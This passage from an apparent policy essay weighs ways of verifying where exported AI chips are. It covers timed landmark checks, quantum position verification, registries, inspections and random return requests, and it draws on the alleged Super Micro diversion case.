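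Challenging all registered sites in the region at the same time would also prevent them from lending chips to each other. A site could still make up for missing chips with unregistered ones, or with chips whose owners are not subject to the check.

### The cost to honest users

A 10-millisecond task once an hour would take up a negligible share of a chip's time. Interrupting other work would be a bigger burden, because a test that uses the whole GPU cannot run alongside a customer's job. A memory test would also need 48 gigabytes of free space. Freeing that space by copying data out of the GPU takes about a second over a 50-gigabyte-a-second connection, and copying the data back takes another.

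Simultaneous checks suit a cluster that is training one model but are more awkward for a cloud company with hundreds of customers, who would all have to accept an interruption at once. Some chips will also be switched off or awaiting repair. If the operator tolerates 2% missing replies for this reason, a site with 1,000 chips could divert 20 without failing the check, but it could not hide the loss of 600.

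Checking the results takes computing power too. Ivanov and colleagues needed 21.6 seconds on a server with two AMD processors to check the result of one half-second task, and 102 seconds on an Intel server. At the faster rate, checking 1,000 results would take six hours. Shortening the task to 10 milliseconds would cut this to about seven minutes, and an operator with its own GPU could check them much faster. The operator could also calculate the correct answers before sending the challenges.

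SAGE might also help identify a chip, because the verifier and the GPU use the checksum to agree on a new secret key after a successful check. In principle, the landmark server could use that key to confirm that a slower hardware fingerprint came from the same GPU. This method would need the stronger version of SAGE, which prevents code changes, and a faster GPU nearby could still defeat it.

### Streams too large to store

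Chandran and colleagues proved that a position check without secrets fails against cooperating attackers. They also proposed a protocol that gets around this result by assuming that the attackers can store only a limited amount of data. With one landmark server west of the claimed location and another east of it, the protocol works as follows.

1. The western server broadcasts a random stream that is too long for the attackers to store. The eastern server sends a short key, timed to reach the claimed location together with the stream.
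2. A device at that location uses the key to select parts of the stream as it passes, and sends the result to the western server.
3. The western server checks the result and its arrival time.

A cheater to the west sees the stream before knowing which parts to keep, while one to the east learns the key early but receives the stream too late to answer on time. In three dimensions, the protocol uses four servers and three streams, and the result from each stream helps unlock the key for the next. The servers choose these keys in advance, so they need not store the streams either.

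It is difficult to send more data than a cheater can store. Suppose a cheater waits 300 km west of the site. At the speed of light, the key arrives there 2 milliseconds after the matching part of the stream, so the cheater needs to store only 2 milliseconds of data. On a connection of 400 gigabits a second, that is 100 megabytes, which would fit in a phone's memory. Filling a server's one terabyte of memory would take 10,000 such connections.

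Buhrman and colleagues consider this setting relatively hard to justify in practice. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) adds that the original security proofs rely on another strong assumption, namely that an attacker cannot compute joint functions of its inputs.

Even if the assumptions held, the protocol would help little with AI chips, because an ordinary computer at the claimed location could process the stream as an honest device does, without storing it.

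### A stored file as evidence of place

*GoAT* (Maram, Bentov and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a storage company keeps a copy of a file in a particular region. It uses anchors, internet servers at known locations that sign the current time together with any number a client sends. The company proves the file's location in four steps.

1. It contacts a nearby anchor and receives a signed timestamp.
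2. It signs that response, reads randomly selected parts of the file and calculates a short commitment to them.
3. It sends the anchor a number that depends on the signature and the commitment, and receives a second signed timestamp.
4. It later completes the proof that the commitment came from the right file. Anyone can check this proof and the gap between the timestamps.

If the commitment arrives soon after the challenge is sent, whoever made it had access to the file near the anchor. Postponing the full proof keeps slow calculations out of the timed part, which improved accuracy by up to 20 times in some cases.

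Some ordinary websites can serve as anchors because they include a signed time when they open a secure connection with TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. That time is accurate only to the second, so *GoAT* links many requests in a chain. If 100 linked requests begin and end within the same second, they took less than 10 milliseconds each on average. Maram and colleagues ran a prototype for over a week with five anchors in the United States and five in Britain, and located files to within 1,000 km, or 500 km in the best cases.

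The file is not secret, so stealing a key does not provide a copy of it. But files are easy to copy, and the check is meant to pass when a copy is in the right region. With chips, the operator instead wants to know where the original chip is.

An operator could use chip memory to hold the "file" by filling the memory of 1,000 H200s with random data and requesting small pieces at random. But the data would total about 141 terabytes, which fits on a few large solid-state drives that can find a small piece in about a tenth of a millisecond. A smuggler could leave the drives in Singapore and take all the chips. Chip memory's advantage over the drives is speed rather than capacity, so a useful test would have to require reading much of the memory at once, as the 48-gigabyte task does.

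The timestamp system is easier to reuse. A chip could request timestamps from independent anchors, and an accused exporter or a court could then check the evidence without trusting the operator's clock. But the anchors sign their timestamps with RSA or elliptic curves, so an attacker with a quantum computer that can break those signatures could forge both timestamps and make any distance look short. An ordinary landmark check avoids this weakness because the server measures the time itself. An operator who adopts anchors should therefore require post-quantum signatures from them.

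### Measuring a photon at the claimed place

Quantum position verification is designed to stop proxies around a site from imitating a device inside it. The simplest form encodes a random bit in a photon's polarization in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring the photon in the correct basis gives the bit, while measuring it in the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the original information.

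1. A landmark server to the west sends the photon, and one to the east sends a message naming the basis. They time both to reach the claimed location together.
2. The device there measures the photon in that basis and immediately sends the bit to both servers.
3. The servers check the bit and both arrival times, then repeat the exchange many times.

Cheaters on either side of the site cannot both keep the photon and forward a copy, because no one can copy an unknown quantum state. If the western cheater keeps the photon until the basis arrives, the answer reaches the eastern server too late, and if the western cheater forwards it to the eastern cheater, the answer reaches the western server too late. Buhrman and colleagues calculated that cheaters without shared entanglement can pass at most about 89% of rounds, so their chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is at most about 1 in 100,000.

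Cheaters can break the protocol if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked. The western cheater measures the photon together with one particle of an entangled pair. This transfers the photon's state, possibly altered, to the eastern cheater's particle and gives the western cheater two bits that describe the alteration. The eastern cheater already knows the basis, so they can measure their particle without waiting for those bits. The cheaters then exchange their information once, work out whether to reverse the measured bit, and both answer on time.

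Lau and Lo (2010) showed in *Insecurity of position-based quantum cryptography protocols against entanglement attacks* that attacks of this kind broke the proposals of the time with certainty. Buhrman and colleagues proved that enough entanglement breaks any such protocol. Newer designs therefore try to make the attack impractical. The basis depends on strings of bits from both servers, so longer strings force the attackers to use more entanglement, while an honest device still handles only one photon per round.

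### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) reported first results but not a full demonstration. Three experiments that followed in 2026 were more complete.

Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, 2026) used entangled photons to verify position without having to trust the quantum equipment. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (*Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, 2026) used weak laser pulses, which are easier to make than single photons, and located the device to within 75 m. Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, 2026) had the device create the entangled photons itself and send one of each pair to a server, so that photons lost on the way do not weaken the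 security of the check.

| Experiment | Distance | Time for one check | Attackers the test excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | 195 m between servers | 2 to 4 minutes | Those who share almost no entanglement |
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | 2 km between servers | About 5 seconds | Those with fewer than 10 million perfect entangled pairs a second |
| Kon and colleagues | About 60 m to the device | 22 minutes | Those who use the same strategy every round and have limited access to the function that sets the basis |

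The experiment by Fan-Yuan and colleagues protects most convincingly against attackers who use entanglement, since they would need over 100 times as much of it as current equipment can supply. The version that Kavuri and colleagues tested would fail if attackers had two entangled pairs per round of the kind the experiment's own source produces, although longer challenges would fix this. Kon and colleagues used challenges of only four bits from each server. At their current speed, collecting enough data to exclude attackers who vary their strategy would take about a month, and the server would also need faster optical switches.

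All three setups need specialized equipment at the site, including fast optical switches and single-photon detectors. Fan-Yuan and colleagues also used a one-terabit lookup table and hollow-core fiber, which carries light at almost its vacuum speed. Kon and colleagues built their system from commercial parts and estimate that better fiber could extend its range beyond 100 km, enough to cover Singapore, though they have not tested it at that distance.

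*Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a theoretical design that could remove the quantum link to the landmark servers. Several entangled devices would sit inside a protected area such as a data center. The servers would send them ordinary messages and check the correlations in their replies. This would avoid losing photons over long distances but still require quantum equipment at the site.

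For a chip registered in Singapore, these methods would stop a smuggler from using proxies in Kuala Lumpur, Kuching and Jakarta to imitate a device between them. The smuggler would need equipment in Singapore itself, but this can be the same optical system that an honest data center would install, which works with or without a GPU beside it. Passing the test shows, according to Kavuri and colleagues, that someone performed a quantum operation in the target region, but that operation does not involve a GPU.

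Having the GPU sign the result would link it to the quantum optical equipment only if the GPU's key were still secret. Building the equipment into the GPU is not realistic with current technology, partly because the most efficient detectors work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. An inspector who found the equipment in Singapore would therefore still have to count the GPUs.

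## Finding substituted chips through records and inspections

### Chip registries

An inspector who counts the GPUs at a site needs to know how many should be there. A chip registry would provide that number. The registry IAPS describes might list each chip's serial number, buyer and deployment site.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have such a registry. It holds export licenses and filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show total past shipments, not what a site has today. Only data centers with a special BIS authorization must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or change the ownership of a controlled AI chip. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) partly meets this proposal by letting US-headquartered companies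 avoid the new license for Singapore and four other countries only if they meet reporting requirements.

A registry cannot expose a proxy by itself, because the smuggler supplied the entry for chip X and knows where the proxy has to be. Investigators need to compare the registry with something the smuggler doesn't control, such as the building's power supply. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs roughly 12.5 megawatts at full load, so if the registered building has a 2-megawatt supply, most of the chips cannot be running there.

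Trade records are another independent source. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) combines Chinese government records with trade and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Records like these could show that restricted chips were reaching China even if every registered chip passed its location check. But they rarely identify individual chips, and two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

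Finding the hardware itself is much stronger evidence. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced a server found in Shanghai to a shipment to Malaysia. If the chips in a server like that were still passing location checks in Malaysia, investigators would know that someone had recovered their keys. They would then have reason to doubt every pass by chips of the same model.

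US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker does not depend on the chip's key and works while the chip is still in its crate, but the authorities put trackers only in shipments they already consider risky.

### Two replies from one identity

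If chip X and its proxy both answer landmark servers, the operator sees the same key in two places. For example, a server in Singapore might get a reply signed with that key that must have come from within 400 km, and a minute later a server in Hong Kong might get one from within 200 km. Two devices must then have the key, because no chip can travel between those areas in a minute.

A counter can help when the replies are hours apart. Each signed reply would include a number one higher than the last, so two devices signing independently would soon use the same number. A smuggler could prevent repeated numbers only by keeping the two devices synchronized.

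But a smuggler can avoid duplicates by keeping the diverted chip from answering, so duplicates are most likely when someone makes a mistake. For example, a buyer in Shenzhen who doesn't know about the proxy might use Nvidia's attestation service. The landmark operator would need access to that service's records to notice this.

Duplicate detection works better when a smuggler copies the identity of someone else's chip, because the honest owner's chip keeps answering and the operator has a good chance of seeing both sets of responses. This makes it hard to disguise unregistered chips as those of honest owners, but it does little against a smuggler who uses the identities of their own diverted chips.

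### Changed and missing replies

IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to respond and investigating if that time suddenly increases or decreases. A proxy might cause a change because it can sign faster than a GPU. A new network connection can have the same effect, so a change is only a reason to look closer.

Comparing a chip's response delays with its earlier ones can reveal a substitution only if the real chip has answered from the registered site before. If a smuggler sends the chips straight to Shenzhen, a proxy at the registered site in Singapore can answer every check from the first one, and its timing becomes the baseline. A smuggler who installs the chips in Singapore first can record their delays and program the proxy to imitate them.

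Hardware failures are harder to imitate. At the replacement rate mentioned earlier, about 45 of 10,000 GPUs would need replacing each year, so a fleet with no replacements would look suspicious. The smuggler could invent some failures, but if the manufacturer asked for the broken chips, the smuggler would have to bring them back from China.

While keys are secret, missing replies are the main sign of diversion. A proxy can remove that sign by replying in a chip's place, but only after the smuggler has recovered that chip's key. By the rough estimate given earlier, a fast quantum computer would recover about 20 of Nvidia's keys a day. If a smuggler moved 10,000 chips before starting to recover keys, most of them would not reply for months. Recovering the keys first would avoid this but delay the move.

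Chips in storage also don't reply. The operator needs to limit how long an owner can leave chips unplugged before an inspector visits. Otherwise, the owner could attribute any number of missing replies to storage.

### The Super Micro case

Even when inspectors visit a warehouse, smugglers can show them fake servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, an American company, to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user, and had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To satisfy Super Micro's compliance team, the defendants then allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the Southeast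 Asian company was supposedly storing the real servers.

The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One auditor was not present. The television station KEYT reports that Ting-Wei Sun, one of the defendants, allegedly provided photos and videos of the dummy servers while the buyer paid for the auditor's entertainment elsewhere.

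On December 18, 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the Commerce inspector and the company's auditors were shown the same props.

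Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

If the allegations are true, an inspector could have matched every serial number to the records without seeing a working GPU. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit shipping records, a rack map and the names of their representatives in advance. Inspectors would then check the representatives' credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and confirm that the equipment works.

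Owners can also prepare if they know when inspectors are coming, which is why Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for listing only "periodic" audits. The defendants allegedly swapped the stickers the day before the visit, which supports this criticism.

Video inspections would spare inspectors from traveling to the data center. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having staff carry a camera around the data center while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code. This makes it harder to use old or AI-generated footage, but the video doesn't show whether a server with blinking lights has GPUs inside.

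### Testing the machine

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then asking a powered-on chip for a cryptographic attestation. This would expose the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a replica has no device key. But once smugglers can recover keys, they can put a small computer inside the replica to sign the attestation.

The inspector therefore has to confirm that the server contains a working GPU, which a performance test can do. As in a supervised key enrollment, the inspector uses a trusted computer and keeps the server off the network. The inspector then gives the server a task that needs the GPUs' speed, such as the large memory read described earlier, which can run for minutes. The inspector can also measure the server's power use. Eight H200s draw up to about 5.6 kilowatts, while a small hidden computer might use a few hundred watts.

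Passing the test shows that the server has GPUs of the right speed, but they may not be the registered ones. A smuggler with several sites could move one set of working GPUs from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Comparing each GPU with a fingerprint recorded at the factory would prevent this. Without factory records, inspectors could visit all the smuggler's sites on the same day so that one set of GPUs couldn't be counted twice.

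Testing a random sample of servers can be enough. At ten minutes per server, testing 29 servers would take about five hours, while testing all 1,250 in a 10,000-GPU cluster would take five weeks. The inspector should choose the servers after arriving, so that the owner cannot prepare them.

### Asking for random chips back

The same kind of sampling works for the random return requests described earlier, with their deadline of 24 to 48 hours. A proxy in Singapore can sign for chip X but cannot put chip X in a box. If a fraction p of the chips is diverted and the agency requests n chips at random, the chance of selecting at least one diverted chip is

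P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are diverted, the chance that all 29 requested chips are in the right place is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the agency has about a 95% chance of selecting at least one diverted chip. For a large fleet, the number of requests needed depends on the share of chips diverted and hardly at all on the fleet's size.

| Share of chips diverted | Random requests for a 95% chance of selecting one |
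|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Smugglers who divert most of a shipment would be easy to catch this way. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Taiwan accuse nine people in a case where 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China. A random sample of four servers would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of the 74.

A small scheme is much harder to find in a large fleet. If a country has 100,000 registered chips and one site has diverted all 1,000 of its chips, the agency would need about 300 requests across the whole country. It would do better to sample each site separately, starting with the riskiest. Nobody knows what share of diverted chips to expect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025.

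The calculation assumes that a diverted chip cannot get back in time. This is doubtful for Singapore, since a flight from Shenzhen takes about four hours. With 10% of the chips diverted, a smuggler would have to retrieve only about three of the 29 within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier, but the smuggler could fly the chips to Singapore and hand them to the courier there. A deadline of a few hours would be safer, though harder for honest owners to meet.

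The agency must also check that it has received the right chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could send a replica or put the requested serial number on a different chip. Testing the returned chip with the agency's own computer would catch most such attempts, and a factory fingerprint would provide a further check.

Honest owners would lose the use of a few GPUs, which BIS could replace temporarily from a reserve. The embassies that receive the chips would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

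### Does timing still beat inspection on cost?

The CSET study by Feldgoise and colleagues assessed five types of location check: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes the timed checks. It found that mail-in inspections, which resemble return requests, fell short on security, but Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective. The short flight from Shenzhen is a reason to side with CSET unless the return deadline is very tight.

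Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timed checks with physical inspections. Timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

That result almost certainly assumes that most device keys stay secret. If every smuggler used a proxy, timed checks would find no diverted chips, however cheap the checks were, and inspections would do better by finding even one. The scenarios therefore cannot include that case if inspections never do better in any of them. The security rating depends on the same assumption, because a smuggler with a recovered key can pass a timed check without falsifying any measurement.

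Timed checks could still be the better value if only some smugglers had recovered keys. Suppose they find R times as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections while keys are secret, and proxies then hide a fraction q of the diverted chips. Inspections become the better value when

q > 1 − 1/R

If timed checks start out ten times as cost-effective as inspections, inspections do better only when proxies hide more than 90% of diverted chips. The threshold falls to 50% if timed checks start out only twice as cost-effective.

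The published costs suggest the initial advantage could be large. Landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, as given earlier, or $25 to $125 per chip each year if they checked 100,000 chips. Even $12.5 million is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027. Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections costly but give no price. If a visit cost $20,000, $12.5 million would pay for 625 visits a year, which could cover the largest sites but not every small customer.

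### What the check is worth against different smugglers

IAPS expected timed checks combined with a registry to make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone except a state. Recovered keys weaken that conclusion more for some types of smuggler than for others.

| Who has the diverted chips | Access to recovered keys | What the timed check still does |
|---|---|---|
| A company that depends on regulators' goodwill | Unlikely to seek it | Finds chips that an employee or customer moved without permission |
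| A small reseller or shell company | Only if someone else supplies the keys | Catches diversion until such a supplier appears |
| A large smuggling ring | Possibly, through physical extraction | Adds the cost of extracting a key from every chip |
| A state | More likely than anyone else | Very little once it has the keys |

These groups may not stay separate. A proxy is mostly software, so a state that wanted more chips could recover keys and give them to the smugglers who supply it. O'Gara and colleagues think chips need protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states. Such protection would help prevent attackers from extracting keys from chips, but not from recovering them with a quantum computer.

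There is still a good case for a check that some smugglers can evade. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after export. Even a partial check would help it decide where to send its few inspectors. Feldgoise adds that forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion could deter some of them, though nobody can know how many. The people who allegedly used a hair dryer to fool inspectors may not have been able to extract thousands of keys.

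A regulator who wants to know whether someone has physically smuggled a chip needs to know where it is. But location doesn't prove legitimate use, and some critics doubt that it is worth knowing at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Regulators therefore also need to check who the customers are.

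False assurance is the more serious danger. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. Regulators could repeat the mistake if they treated a passed timing check as proof and stopped looking, because a proxy would make the check confirm what the smuggler has declared.

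The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the Chip Security Act for letting companies choose between physical and software checks. That flexibility would be risky if companies could avoid inspections by choosing a timed check. BIS should use timed checks to find suspicious chips and also inspect some of the chips that pass. If proxies were answering for 10% of the chips that passed, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such chip.
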